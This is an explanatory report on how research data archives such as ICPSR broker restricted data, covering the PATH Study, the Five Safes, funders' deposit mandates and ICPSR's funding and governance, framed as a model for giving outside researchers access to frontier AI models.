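# Research data archives as governance models for brokering access to frontier AI models

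## What does a research data intermediary do?

A research data intermediary stands between those who hold research data and those who want to study them. It decides who may use which data and how, or carries out such decisions made by others. The Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research (ICPSR), at the University of Michigan, has done this for social scientists since 1962, and the UK Data Archive has since 1967. The US Census Bureau's research data centers let outsiders use government records, and UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to its volunteers' health data.

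The vast majority of ICPSR's holdings are public-use files with no restrictions on access. An intermediary releases restricted data only to approved people under a signed agreement, because someone could identify individuals in the data.

An agency that holds such data could deal with researchers itself, but Desai, Ritchie and Welpton explain in *Five Safes* (2016) why agencies often do this badly. The data are most useful for research when many people can use them, yet the agency usually collected them under an explicit or implied promise of confidentiality. It may also interpret the law cautiously, have little money for the computers and staff needed for safe access, and know little about how academics work. An intermediary can spread those costs over many datasets and apply the same knowledge of academic work to all of them.

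### One restricted dataset, from deposit to publication

The Population Assessment of Tobacco and Health (PATH) Study has interviewed a national sample of Americans, both users and non-users of tobacco, since 2013. Its sponsors are the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) and the tobacco centre of the Food and Drug Administration, which wanted evidence for regulating tobacco. Westat, a research firm, runs the study under contract. The first round covered 45,971 adults and young people, according to ICPSR's *Population Assessment of Tobacco and Health (PATH) Study [United States] Restricted-Use Files* (2026), and its adult questionnaire file alone has 2,021 variables.

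Suppose an economist wants to know whether a state's tax on e-cigarettes changed what teenagers there smoked, so she needs to know which state each respondent lived in. ICPSR's *Restricted-use Data Deposit and Dissemination Procedures* (2022) calls this kind of detail an indirect identifier. Unlike a name or a Social Security number, it doesn't identify anyone by itself, but it may when combined with a date of birth or an unusual job. Public-use files leave such details out, while restricted files keep them so that researchers can answer questions like hers.

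The work starts with the deposit. A depositor (the researcher, agency or company that hands data to an archive) can accept the archive's standard terms or negotiate a formal agreement, which the depositor's institution and the University of Michigan both sign. The formal agreement gives the depositor more control because it sets how ICPSR stores the data, under what conditions ICPSR releases it, and what later users must promise. It also obliges ICPSR to monitor and enforce those promises.

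Staff then curate the data. They look for identifiers and may blur them, for example by turning exact dates into intervals or incomes into bands. They work on virtual desktops cut off from the internet and sign a confidentiality pledge every year. This work takes time. The release dates in ICPSR's *PATH Study FAQs* (2026) show that the restricted files for the eight main rounds came out 12 to 19 months after interviewing ended, and that public versions for the first seven rounds followed three to eight months later. The dates don't show how much of the delay was due to Westat and how much to the archive.

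When the economist applies, ICPSR's *Virtual Data Enclave (VDE) User Guide* (2025) requires the lead investigator to hold a PhD or another terminal degree and to explain, in at most 3,800 characters, what the project adds to existing knowledge and why other data will not do. She must also send the team's CVs, a letter from an ethics board approving or exempting the project, and a data use agreement signed by an official authorized to bind her university. To request state codes, she must submit one more form.

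ICPSR staff make the decision, usually within two to four weeks. For data that researchers download, ICPSR says it checks only the security measures and whether the paperwork is complete, and does not evaluate scientific merit as a journal or grant panel would. Waiting times vary between its archives. ICPSR's *The VDE Application Process* gives about a week for the demographic archive, while SOMAR, the social media archive, allows up to six weeks.

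Once approved, the economist analyses PATH in a secure environment (also called an enclave or trusted research environment), a controlled room or remote computer system where people can analyse restricted data but not take them away. She connects remotely from her own computer, but the files and everything she makes from them stay on servers in Michigan, and the system blocks copying, emailing and downloading. She may not take screenshots or write figures down on paper. While logged in, she must keep her office door shut and her screen out of sight of any window. Access lasts two years, and she can ask for two more.

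When she has results, ICPSR staff check them for identifying detail before anything leaves the secure environment, a step called output checking. She puts her tables in a designated folder with a memo and requests a review. Staff take requests one at a time in order of arrival and aim to finish each review in ten business days, though a request may go back and forth several times. Cleared results count as public, and she can publish them anywhere. She may not publish the vetting requirements, presumably because a reader who knew the thresholds could work backwards from the tables to identifying detail. She cites the dataset in her paper and, after publication, reports the paper to ICPSR, which adds it to a bibliography.

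The user guide also suggests how much slower access could be without a third party. ICPSR writes its data use agreement to apply to everyone unchanged. A university that wants different wording has to negotiate with the University of Michigan, which can add several months. It has to negotiate again for its next project, even if Michigan accepted the same changes last time. If every agency negotiated separately with every university, such delays could become normal.

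### Four jobs, in one body or several

The economist's paper depended on four jobs: keeping the data, deciding who may use them, running the place where people use them, and paying for it all. ICPSR did the first three. NIDA funds the National Addiction and Health Data Archive Program, the part of ICPSR that handles PATH.

Different organizations can do different parts of an intermediary's work. ICPSR's *I am requesting access to restricted use data* explains that a researcher's own university may run the secure environment if it documents its system and the archive's staff find it good enough. The archive still decides who gets access. The main US statistical agencies divide the work differently. According to *Standard Application Process*, a notice to applicants, a researcher can use one website to request data from several agencies for the same project, but the agency that owns each dataset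 reviews and decides on the request for it.

The most delicate of these questions is who decides, because data owners have interests of their own. Desai and colleagues ask what an owner should do about a project whose results might be critical of the owner or give a damaging impression of the people in the data. An intermediary that applies published criteria removes some of the temptation to refuse such projects, but not all of it, since a depositor can write conditions into the deposit agreement before any researcher applies.

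Dividing the work also creates friction. In *Future Data Services Phase 1* (2025), the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), the main public funder of British social science, describes "broken and outdated processes" that impede researchers. ESRC funded nine pilots to support the review behind that report, which are listed in UKRI's *Future data services*. One tried to align the policies of separate secure environments so that a project could use data from different jurisdictions.

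### Archives and brokers

A data archive keeps its own preserved copy of the data it provides, while an access broker arranges access to something that another party still holds. ICPSR is an archive for PATH. The US agencies' shared application website is closer to a broker, because it passes on requests for data that the agencies still control.

An archive with a copy of the data can keep serving researchers, within the terms of the deposit, even if the original holder loses interest, runs out of money or changes its mind. A broker holds no copy, so it can provide access only while the holder cooperates, but it avoids much of the expense of storage and curation and cannot leak the data.

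PATH illustrates both situations. Its participants answered questionnaires and gave blood and urine samples, and a separate programme handles requests for the samples. ICPSR notes that this programme went on hiatus on 24 April 2025 and stopped taking applications. Researchers could still apply for the questionnaire files in the archive, and a new round of those files appeared a year later.

An archive that holds a copy of a dataset may still be restricted in what it can do with it. PATH's early consent forms let participants ask for their data to be destroyed, a clause that the study dropped from its fourth round onwards. The sponsors also cannot release the tobacco advertisements shown in the first round, because of a contract with the firms that supplied them. An archive may also agree to preserve a collection but give it to no one until a set date.

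A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The broker's position is the relevant one for such a model because the company that trained the model usually holds it, while outside researchers want access to study its behaviour and test the company's claims independently.

### The Five Safes

Intermediaries of both kinds have to judge whether a proposed use is safe enough. Many use the Five Safes, a framework that divides this judgement into five tests. It was devised in 2003 to describe a secure laboratory at the UK's Office for National Statistics, and a range of British secure environments have since adopted it, according to the Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023).

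| Test | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this use of the data appropriate? | A US statistical agency considers an application only if it has a statistical purpose. |
| Safe people | Will the researchers use the data properly? | Everyone who logs in to ICPSR's remote enclave completes training and a quiz each year. |
| Safe data | How easily could someone identify a person in the data? | A curator replaces exact dates of birth with age groups. |
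| Safe settings | Does the place of access limit unauthorised use? | A researcher studying prison inmates works in a room in Ann Arbor, on a computer with no internet connection, with a member of staff present. |
| Safe outputs | Could the published results give anyone away? | A checker holds back a table in which one cell describes only three people. |

"Safe" here is a matter of degree. Desai and colleagues want an agency to answer each of the five questions separately and then judge the answers together. When deciding whether epidemiologists may use a dataset, for example, the agency should first judge whether the purpose is proper, assuming that everything else is in order. It should consider the computer system afterwards, because the system has no bearing on the purpose. A plan can still be acceptable if it does poorly on one test. Nobody controls who uses a file on the open internet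 or for what project, so its safety has to come from the data. ICPSR's on-site room, reserved for about 50 highly sensitive studies, relies instead on strict control of the setting, and the data stay detailed.

Ritchie and Tava argue in *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?* that the five tests are not equally important. They put the purpose first because it raises the question of whether the benefit to society outweighs the loss of privacy, and the other tests mostly put the answer into practice. This seems right, and Ritchie, who also co-wrote the 2016 paper, is hardly hostile to the framework. But they concede that much of the benefit and loss cannot be measured, so an intermediary still has the least to measure on the test that matters most.

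The 2016 paper goes against some common practice in managing researchers. It reports that most breaches by academics are mistakes, and that most of the rest come from researchers who find a rule inconvenient and ignore it. Threats of prosecution have little effect, since its authors know of no national statistics office that has brought a criminal case against a researcher. Losing access or funding worries researchers more, and training that explains the reasons for the rules works better still. The authors also doubt that seniority is a guide to trustworthiness, though their evidence is conversation with colleagues. This view conflicts somewhat with ICPSR's requirement of a terminal degree.

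Output checkers can apply fixed rules, such as requiring every cell in every table to describe at least ten people. A program or a clerk with no statistical training can apply such a rule, but it blocks some harmless results and can pass harmful ones, because in certain tables a cell can reveal information about someone however many people it describes. Alternatively, a trained checker can treat the threshold as a rule of thumb and relax or tighten it after hearing the researcher's case. Desai and colleagues recommend this approach for research and cite a claim that the first such system cost about a tenth as much to run as comparable ones in Europe, though they admit that such comparisons are difficult. Researchers and checkers must both understand what makes a result risky, so part of the saving must be spent on training.

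Some facilities give researchers no direct access to the data. With a remote job server, the researcher sends a program, the data owner runs it, and only the results come back. Fixed rules work well here because a machine can check compliance.

### Who pays

Research data intermediaries get most of their money from five sources. Universities pay membership dues so that their people get access; some restricted files at ICPSR are free only to staff and students of member institutions, according to ICPSR's *Accessing Restricted-use Data*. Governments and research councils provide public grants, and UKRI's social science council has funded the UK Data Service this way since 2012. Under sponsor contracts, agencies pay archives to look after and release data from the agencies' own studies. Researchers pay user fees and may have to buy a licence for each person entering a secure environment, though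 PATH doesn't charge. Data suppliers pay a single deposit fee for long-term care of their data.

Repositories rely on some of these routes more than others. For *Income Streams for Data Repositories*, Dillo, Hodson and de Waard (2016) interviewed managers at 22 repositories. Just over half got between 67 and 100 per cent of their income from a central grant or contract, which the funder typically reviewed every three to five years. Only one relied mainly on charges to users, and it sold them enhanced data. Charging for access to publicly funded data conflicts with the principle that such data should be open. The sample was small and leaned towards the natural sciences, so the proportions may not hold for social science archives.

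Restricted data is awkward to fund because its costs rise with use. Preparing a public-use file is expensive, but once it is done, another thousand users add almost nothing to the cost. A secure environment needs money for as long as it runs, and every table that a person checks by hand adds to the bill. A fixed grant therefore suits a public-use file fairly well, while in a secure environment more researchers mean either a larger budget or a longer queue.

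## Why do researchers and agencies hand over their data?

Researchers have reasons not to give their data to an archive. Cleaning and documenting a dataset takes time, the work tends to fall at the end of a grant when little money is left, and a rival may use the data to publish the next finding first. Many public funders therefore impose a deposit mandate, which requires researchers to archive the data from funded work or make it available to others in some other way. These mandates vary widely in what they require.

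### ESRC's duty to deposit

ESRC's research data policy (2021) requires grant holders to "formally deposit all data created or repurposed during the lifetime of the grant" within three months of the grant's end. When applying for a grant, researchers who want to collect new data must show that no suitable data already exist, submit a plan for managing and sharing the new data, and budget for preparing them. ESRC pays its archive separately for long-term preservation, and UKRI's *Making your research data open* confirms that the UK Data Service charges depositors no fee. Researchers who want to publish first can ask for an embargo, generally of up to 12 months from the end of the grant.

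ESRC grants exceptions only to researchers who show that they cannot share the data and have tried to overcome the obstacles. Failing to ask participants for consent to share doesn't qualify unless an ethics review deliberately approved the omission. Without this rule, researchers could avoid the requirement to share data by writing a narrow consent form.

ESRC may withhold the final payment from a grant holder who misses the deadline. UKRI's *Publishing your research findings* instead says that the researcher cannot apply for new funding until she has deposited the data and told the UK Data Service where they are.

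The mandate doesn't guarantee that any particular archive will receive data. ESRC confirms in its answers to common questions that grant holders don't generally have to use the UK Data Service. A university's own repository may be acceptable, though the researcher must still add a catalogue record to ReShare, the service's self-deposit repository. If she deposits the data in ReShare, staff check them against ethical and legal requirements before release, according to the UK Data Service's *Self-curated data repository*. The rule was weaker in 2014, when ESRC expected only an "offer" of data to its data centre within the same three months, according to a copy of *Overview of funders' data policies* from that year.

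A common policy will soon replace ESRC's. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for the British research councils, published a data policy in October 2026 for funding opportunities that open on or after 1 April 2027. It replaces multiple existing policies, according to Innovate UK's *UKRI publishes new research data policy*.

### American rules and the duty to plan

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the US government's medical research funder, and one of its institutes co-sponsors PATH. NIH's Data Management and Sharing Policy, in effect since 25 January 2023, requires "submission of a Data Management and Sharing Plan" and "compliance with the awardee's plan" once NIH has approved it (NIH, 2020). The consultation on the draft policy drew 203 responses, and many respondents asked NIH to make sharing the default. NIH declined, saying that the final policy "does not create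 a uniform requirement to share all scientific data".

NIH expects researchers to share as much data as is appropriate and to explain any legal, ethical or technical reason for holding data back. Shared data must be accessible by the time of the related publication or the end of the award, whichever comes first. NIH strongly encourages researchers to use an established repository but doesn't require it. ESRC grant holders must deposit their data unless they can justify an exception, while NIH grant holders largely set their own obligations in a plan of two pages or less, which NIH then enforces.

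The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields, has long expected investigators to share their primary data "at no more than incremental cost and within a reasonable time", without specifying where or by what date. NSF introduced updated requirements for new awards in December 2025 and January 2026, including a data management and sharing plan, according to a tracker of agency policies from the open-access advocacy group SPARC. A stricter policy that NSF drafted in 2026 would have required researchers to deposit both manuscripts and datasets in its own public access repository at or before publication, according to R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access, disallows grant funds to pay for it*. Even if NSF adopted this rule, the data would go to the funder's repository and not necessarily to an independent archive.

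The draft also anticipated a wider overhaul of federal grants that the White House budget office proposed in May 2026. In November, NSF dropped its plan to align its rules with that proposal, as van Deelen reported in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (2026). Archives therefore cannot count on the draft deposit rule. The budget office's proposal would let agencies end active grants at any time if priorities changed. A researcher who lost a grant this way might have neither a complete dataset nor the money to prepare one for deposit.

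The agencies' policies stem from a White House memorandum. In *Ensuring Free, Immediate, and Equitable Access to Federally Funded Research*, Nelson (2022), then the acting head of the White House science office, told agencies that data underlying peer-reviewed papers should be "freely available and publicly accessible by default at the time of publication". She did not address researchers directly, and she only recommended that agencies update their policies by the end of 2025.

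The next administration issued its own guidance alongside the memorandum. A May 2025 executive order on "Gold Standard Science" set nine principles for federally funded research, and guidance issued that June encouraged researchers to share data and code in public repositories, according to the American Educational Research Association's *OSTP Issues Guidance for Implementing “Gold Standard Science” Executive Order*. Many agencies have linked their plans under the order to the 2022 requirements, according to SPARC's *Policy & Advocacy*. The public-access effort therefore survived the change of administration, at least as formal policy. By 4 May 2026, SPARC counted 20 agencies with updated policies in effect and nine without them, including the departments of defense, transportation and veterans affairs.

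Most of the effect on archives will be delayed, because many of the new data policies cover only new awards. A project that starts in 2026 may not have data to deposit for several years.

### Promises and deliveries

A data availability statement in a published paper explains where the data are or how to get them. UKRI makes this statement a condition of funding, according to *UKRI grant holders don’t forget your data access statement*, a notice to staff at Liverpool John Moores University. Many authors write only that they will provide the data on request.

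Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak tested whether researchers keep their promises to share data in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (2022). Of 3,556 articles that BioMed Central published in January 2019, 1,792 had authors who said they were willing to share their data. When all of them were asked for it, only 254 replied, and 122 (6.8 per cent) sent any. Authors may respond better to colleagues they know, so the true rate could be higher, but archives are partly meant to let researchers get data without such connections.

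Journal rules work only somewhat better. Alsheikh-Ali, Qureshi and colleagues examined ten papers from each of 50 leading journals for *Public availability of published research data in high-impact journals* (2011). Of the 351 papers covered by a data policy, 59 per cent did not fully follow it. Only 47 of the 500 papers had their full raw data online, and none of the 149 papers without a policy did.

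The wording of a journal's archiving rule seems to matter a great deal. In *Mandated data archiving greatly improves access to research data* (2013), Vines, Andrew and colleagues compared journals with different policies, looking only at papers that used the same kind of genetic analysis. They found data online hardly more often when a journal merely recommended archiving than when it had no policy. When a journal required authors to archive their data and state in the paper where the data were, the odds of finding them were almost a thousand times higher than with no policy. An editor can check such a statement before accepting the paper, when the author most wants something from the journal.

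The articles in all three studies are mainly from biology and medicine and were published before the NIH policy took effect, so the studies can't show whether the policy works. *The Enduring Value of Social Science Research* (Pienta, Alter and Lyle, 2010) examined social science data collections from NSF and NIH grants. Very few had reached an archive or institutional repository, while informal sharing between researchers was much more common.

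Data plans are harder to judge, because someone has to follow a project for years to learn whether the researcher kept to the plan. *ESRC Research Data Policy in a Changing Landscape* (Allanson, Daly and colleagues, 2025), an independent review commissioned by ESRC, assessed a sample of plans from funding applications. These plans show what applicants intended, but not what they later deposited.

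### Why funders rarely have much hold

NIH's penalties are often weaker than they look in its documents. NIH makes the approved plan a condition of the award, and may respond to a breach by adding further conditions or ending the grant. But deposit often falls due only when the grant ends, which is too late to terminate it. After that, NIH "may" take the breach into account when the researcher's institution next applies for funding. This is a weak threat to an individual researcher, since the institution has many others and NIH has not committed to considering the breach.

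ESRC's penalties are better timed. ESRC can withhold the final payment until after the deposit deadline, and a bar on new applications affects the person who failed to deposit. Desai and colleagues observe that researchers worry more about losing funding than about prosecution, which suggests that the bar is a suitable deterrent. But it does not deter someone who is retiring or leaving academic work.

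A funder also has reasons not to use its powers. If it ends a productive project over missing files, it loses research it has largely paid for. It may not be able to tell whether a confidentiality claim is genuine without examining the data. A researcher can also technically comply by depositing a file too badly documented for anyone else to use, and checking for this takes skilled staff. In its consultation feedback, UKRI (2026) lists monitoring among the themes respondents raised and says it is still developing a monitoring framework for its new policy.

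A shortage of money alone probably explains some non-compliance. Participants in Allanson and colleagues' review generally supported the deposit requirement, but there was a strong view that funding did not cover the work of preparing data properly. The reviewers recommended a separate budget item for data management, so that universities wouldn't have to pay for it out of overheads. They also wanted to raise the planned limit on data plans from 500 words to 1,500 and to have researchers amend the plans as projects change.

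Researchers can use an NIH award to pay for long-term data preservation, but they cannot legally spend the money after the award period. They therefore have to pay the repository in advance for years of storage, and the repository has to guess what that storage will cost.

### Reasons that do not depend on a mandate

Depositors can gain credit when others cite their data. ESRC requires everyone who uses existing data to cite them formally, and archives give each dataset a permanent identifier so that citations can be found and counted. Pienta and colleagues found that data shared through an archive led to many more publications than unshared data. Part of that difference may come from selection, because researchers are more likely to archive a dataset that others already want. Embargoes help because credit is a weaker motive for a scientist who expects to get several more papers out of the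 data herself.

Depositing data also saves work. A researcher who keeps her own data has to answer requests, explain variables, decide whom to trust and keep the files readable after she has moved on. NIH prefers that researchers deposit data in a repository rather than keep it and provide it on request. It removed a question about data security from its plans because it considered the institutions and repositories holding the data better placed to handle security.

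Handing over data relieves an agency more when the data are restricted, because the agency avoids paying for its own secure environment and dealing with complaints from disappointed applicants. A sponsor contract like the one behind PATH is the most dependable source of data while it lasts, because it specifies what the archive will receive and pays for its upkeep. The contract also gives the archive a reason to keep the sponsor happy.

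### Would archives fill without mandates?

Alsheikh-Ali and colleagues found no full datasets online where no policy applied. The compliance studies might suggest that archives receive data because of mandates rather than goodwill.

Some major archives were collecting data long before research funders asked for it to be shared. The pollster Elmo Roper founded the Roper Center in 1947, and it built its collection from the surveys of commercial polling firms, which no research funder could have compelled to contribute. ICPSR began in 1962 by sharing the University of Michigan's national election surveys with other universities. The UK Data Archive opened in 1967, but ESRC introduced its deposit requirement only in the 1990s, according to Allanson and colleagues. NIH first asked applicants for large awards to address data sharing in 2003, four decades after ICPSR began.

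These early archives mostly collected large surveys. A national survey has many potential users from the start, its producers document it well because a big team has to work with it, and they can justify its cost partly by how many people use it. An archive was a convenience for these producers. A small project lacks these advantages because its data may interest only a handful of people, and the one person who understands them has no budget for explaining them. Mandates matter most for small projects, but funders also have the most trouble checking what those projects hand over.

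The claim seems right for the many small collections but wrong for the large surveys on which the archives built their reputations. Even for small collections, evidence from journals suggests that a mandate achieves little unless someone checks compliance while the researcher still needs something. A grant condition also does not bind a company that takes no grants. Unless a law compels it to share, a company will provide data only while it sees an advantage in it.

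## How is ICPSR funded and governed?

When the political scientist Warren Miller founded ICPSR in 1962, many researchers regarded their data as private capital. Miller asked universities to pay jointly for a shared collection. Each early member paid $2,500 a year, chose one representative and helped elect a small council, according to *ICPSR*, a history by Lyle (2014), then the archive's director of curation. Some scholars feared that a central archive would give Michigan an undue advantage and leave other universities with nothing to trade for interesting datasets. The first councillors worked to calm those fears, and had enough contacts in their fields to persuade colleagues to contribute data.

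ICPSR's paying members still elect its Council, and the University of Michigan still employs its staff. But most of ICPSR's money now comes from sponsors, who cannot vote in Council elections.

### From 25 members to 823

The figures below come from ICPSR's *History* and take no account of inflation.

| Year | Members | Revenue | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962–63 | 25 | $64,300 | not given |
| 1972–73 | 148 | $900,300 | 46 |
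| 1982–83 | 270 | $2.0 million | 62 |
| 1992–93 | 378 | $4.3 million | 80 |
| 2002–03 | 373 | $9.9 million | 112 |
| 2012–13 | 740 | $18.8 million | 115 |
| 2023–24 | 823 | $27.4 million | 162 |

Between 1992–93 and 2002–03, ICPSR's membership fell slightly while its revenue more than doubled. Much of the growth came from federal agencies and foundations that pay ICPSR to run archives on particular subjects. The first of these archives, on ageing, began in 1976, and the second, on criminal justice, began in 1978.

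Dues have therefore become a much smaller share of income. They made up 48 per cent of the budget when a committee reviewed the archive in the late 1980s (Blalock, Bogue and colleagues, 1989, *Report of the ICPSR Review Committee*). By 2011–12 they had fallen to 18 per cent, while grants and contracts brought in 51 per cent (Lyle, Alter and Vardigan, *“The Price of Keeping Knowledge” Workshop*). In the fiscal year ending June 2024, dues came to $4.7 million, or 17 per cent, and sponsored projects to $20.0 million, according to ICPSR's annual report. For fiscal 2026, ICPSR forecast about $4.9 million in dues against a total budget of about $30 million, or roughly 16 per cent.

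Sponsor income also seems less steady than dues. Revenue fell from $16.4 million in 2019–20 to $12.0 million the next year and then more than doubled within two years, while membership stayed between 783 and 825. ICPSR gives no reason for the drop. Staff numbers rose that year, so the timing of payments may explain part of it.

### The operating budget

These percentages understate how much ICPSR relies on its members' dues, because nearly half of the total goes directly into sponsors' projects. The rest is the operating budget, which pays for the staff, computers and services that all the projects share. ICPSR's *October 3-4, 2024 Council Minutes* (2024) put operating revenue at $15.6 million in fiscal 2024, with 30 per cent coming from dues.

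Sponsors supplied the largest part even here, at 54 per cent. Universities add a percentage to most grants to cover indirect costs, which are shared expenses such as buildings and administration. ICPSR receives these payments on its grants and also charges projects for computing.

The summer programme, which teaches statistical methods to about 1,200 people a year, brought in another 12 per cent. But it doesn't subsidize the archive, because in 2024 it lost about $30,000 even before ICPSR paid for $160,000 of scholarships. The university contributed about 3 per cent. The budget for fiscal 2025 included only $40,000 in fees from users of the remote secure environment.

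ICPSR is therefore exposed to any cut in the rate at which funders pay indirect costs. It budgeted for $7.1 million in these payments in fiscal 2025. If that amount halved and nothing else changed, ICPSR would lose about $3.6 million a year, or three quarters of what all its members pay. The Council's budget committee evidently recognized this risk, and by 2025 staff had built a spreadsheet covering more than 160 sponsored projects, partly to estimate the effect of a change in rates.

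### Dues

The $4.9 million forecast for fiscal 2026 averages about $5,950 across 824 members. No band for American universities is close to that average. ICPSR's *Membership for US Colleges and Universities* (2025) lists rates based on a standard classification of American colleges. For fiscal 2027, they range from $600 for a high school and $735 for a community college to $23,705 for the largest research universities. US consumer prices have risen more than tenfold since 1962, so the original $2,500 was worth slightly more than today's top rate. The average is much lower because ICPSR has since admitted hundreds of smaller institutions.

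US nonprofits and universities outside the United States pay according to their size and how much data they use. ICPSR's *Membership for US Nonprofits and International Institutions* (2025) sets four fee levels, from $2,925 to $21,150 in fiscal 2027.

The 2027 rates include a 3 per cent increase for every category. The Council approved it in June 2025 because ICPSR has to give members a year's notice before it raises dues. If every member stayed, the increase would bring in about $147,000, which is less than the $250,000 gap between the fiscal 2026 forecast and its goal. ICPSR therefore depends much more on keeping its members than on raising dues.

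ICPSR has some means of keeping its members. Under its bylaws, a university that leaves loses access to new data and, except in special circumstances, must also stop using everything ICPSR has already provided. This would be hard to enforce on files that professors downloaded years ago, but a university's lawyers may not want to rely on that. ICPSR also assumes that a member will stay and sends the next invoice unless it hears otherwise, and it gives no refunds to those who leave partway through a year, according to its application form (ICPSR, 2025).

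ICPSR is more lenient with members that are short of money. A member that can't pay one year's dues may stay if it agrees to make up the shortfall within five years. In October 2024 ICPSR was also subsidizing seven memberships, because it had found that members it supports are more likely to start paying again than members it drops. Only seven institutions had left in the previous year, and six had joined.

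### What dues buy that grants do not

Grants are a poor source of core funding, the money that keeps an organization running rather than paying for one project. Lyle and colleagues, all from ICPSR, point out that an archive has to plan for decades while grants last three to five years, and that reviewers reward innovation but not reliability or permanence. When they wrote, ICPSR had no long-term commitment from any sponsor, and the university did not underwrite it.

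Indirect costs help to pay for the core, but when a sponsor ends a grant, ICPSR loses both the project money and the overhead. No single member can do comparable damage by leaving, because even a university in the top band supplies less than half of one per cent of all dues.

ICPSR's *Constitution* reserves membership dues for activities and services on behalf of the members. ICPSR therefore cannot use them to support a sponsor's archive that has lost its grant, unless it can argue that the members benefit.

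Dues also give ICPSR a constituency. Each member appoints an official representative, often a librarian or professor, who helps people on campus use the data, promotes the archive and finds the money for next year's dues. The founders also expected members to rally researchers behind major grant applications. A body with one large funder has no comparable group to defend it when that funder loses interest.

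This work is harder now that so much data is free. ICPSR's membership director told the Council in 2024 that people often describe the archive as a "best-kept secret" and that many believe they can get similar resources for free. ICPSR relies heavily on the representatives to persuade their universities otherwise.

### The vote and the Council

Each member in good standing has one vote, which its official representative casts. A community college therefore has the same voting power as a research university that pays 32 times as much. Associate members and subscribers cannot vote. Subscribers, which can include companies, pay dues on a similar scale but receive only data and user support.

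The voting status of foreign universities is less clear. They are members under the bylaws, but the application form puts them in fee bands called "Associate" and states elsewhere that associate memberships carry no vote. Someone from a Canadian university sits on the Council, so foreign institutions are at least not excluded from governing.

The representatives elect a Council of twelve. Councillors serve four years, and six seats are up for election every two years. The Council sets policy and dues, approves the budget, decides how ICPSR may seek grants and contracts, and can demand any information about operations or finances. A member with a complaint goes first to the director and may then file a grievance, which the Council must investigate.

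Sitting councillors have a good deal of influence over who succeeds them. The nominating committee consists of the chair, the other councillors in the second half of their terms, and at least two outsiders whom the chair picks. It proposes the new councillors and the next chair. Representatives can add names, but ICPSR announced that members had "approved" the newest councillors, which suggests that members usually ratify a prepared list. The Council also fills any seat that becomes vacant between elections.

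It is hard for ordinary members to force a change of rules. A petition from 25 members, about 3 per cent of the total, is enough to propose an amendment to the constitution. To pass, the amendment needs votes from two thirds of all eligible representatives, not just two thirds of those voting. That would be about 550 votes if every current member were eligible. The Council can change the bylaws on its own by a two-thirds vote.

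This is a fairly weak form of democracy, but it may suit an organization whose members mostly want reliable data and have little interest in governance. A dissatisfied university can also leave, and the Council has to take that seriously because dues are the part of the budget it controls most directly.

### What the University of Michigan controls

ICPSR's present relationship with the University of Michigan grew out of a bitter dispute. In the 1980s ICPSR belonged to the Center for Political Studies, a unit of Michigan's Institute for Social Research (ISR), and the centre's head appointed ICPSR's director. People on each side believed they were subsidizing the other. Blalock and colleagues found that the conflict went back almost a decade and threatened ICPSR's effectiveness, "if not its very existence".

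The committee predicted that new people in the same jobs would soon be fighting too, and rejected the view, held by some, that a clash of personalities was to blame. The centre focused largely on political science, while ICPSR's members by then came from across the social sciences. The director had to answer to both the centre and the members, and the Council had little control over the director even though the members paid nearly half the bills. The committee recommended that the university move ICPSR out of the centre and that a new agreement give the Council a real part in appointing the director.

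ICPSR's *Memorandum of Agreement*, signed in October 1998, gave the Council much of this. It divides the main decisions as follows.

| Decision | Council | University |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Chooses from two or more nominees | Makes the offer, sets the salary and reviews performance each year |
| Interim director | Chair must agree to any second year | ISR's director makes the appointment |
| Other staff | May hear their grievances | Employs them and has the final say on personnel |
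| Annual budget | Approves or rejects it | ISR first checks that it is sound and follows the rules |
| Dues | Sets the rates | Sends the invoices and holds the money |
| Ending the agreement | May give one year's notice | May give one year's notice |

The Council has less power over the budget in practice than the agreement gives it. If it rejects a budget, the director prepares another. A second rejection counts as a year's notice that the Council wants to leave Michigan. Few councillors would risk that over a disputed spending line, and the Council approved the budgets for fiscal 2025 and 2026 unanimously. It approved the 2025 budget in late September 2024, nearly three months after the fiscal year had begun.

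If the two separated, the members' organization would keep its remaining money and the right to redistribute the data that depositors entrusted to it. The university, which employs the staff, would keep the computers and office equipment. ICPSR would have to find a new host and rebuild its operations there within the year's notice. To make this possible, the agreement requires reserves equal to three months of normal personnel spending plus the expected costs of closing. The threat to leave is therefore credible, though leaving would be expensive. The rights over the data matter most, because without them a new host would have nothing to offer researchers.

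ICPSR and the university have long argued over who subsidizes whom. In fiscal 2024 ICPSR paid about $2.2 million to ISR and the university's provost and received about $417,000 in direct support. This suggests that ICPSR subsidizes the university, although the payments include a building fund, and ICPSR would have to buy space and administration somewhere. The 1989 committee thought that each side could interpret the accounts in its own favour, and this still seems true.

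A change of director is now testing this arrangement. Margaret Levenstein stepped down in 2026 after ten years, and ICPSR announced that her deputy, Trent Alexander, would serve as interim director from 1 September 2026 to 31 August 2027. One year is the longest interim term the university can grant without the agreement of the Council's chair. ICPSR says it and the Council are continuing the search for a permanent director.

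The advertisement for the director's job has changed since the last search. In the version circulated by IASSIST (2015), an association of data professionals, the director reported to both the Council and the head of ISR. The new one, as it appears in Academic Jobs' *Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research (ICPSR) CENTER DIRECTOR*, introduces the post as reporting to the head of ISR. It also calls the post "center director", although the 1989 committee thought that a membership organization should not be an ordinary ISR centre. An advertisement doesn't override the agreement, and the change may only reflect a personnel office's usual phrasing. Still, the person who negotiates the director's salary and conducts the annual reviews is bound to have more day-to-day influence than a Council that normally meets twice a year.

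### The grant terminations of 2025

The Institute of Museum and Library Services, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and NSF ended grants to ICPSR in the first half of 2025. ICPSR's *Council Minutes* (2025) don't give the amounts. Levenstein told the Council in June that the CDC's decision was particularly painful and reflected a wider federal move away from certain kinds of data.

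ICPSR still expected to end the year with a surplus of $1.6 million to $1.7 million, because revenue was higher and spending lower than planned. It held $10 million in reserves, enough to cover about four months of its total budget. Levenstein wanted to raise the reserves to $15 million and suggested a fundraising campaign, which ICPSR had never tried. Individual donations had reached a record in the previous six months, thanks to appeals for DataLumos, ICPSR's repository for government data at risk of disappearing.

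Having many sponsors probably helped, since ICPSR had more than 160 projects and could lose several and keep operating. Membership dues also helped. They came in $200,000 above projections, although some of that was early payment of future dues.

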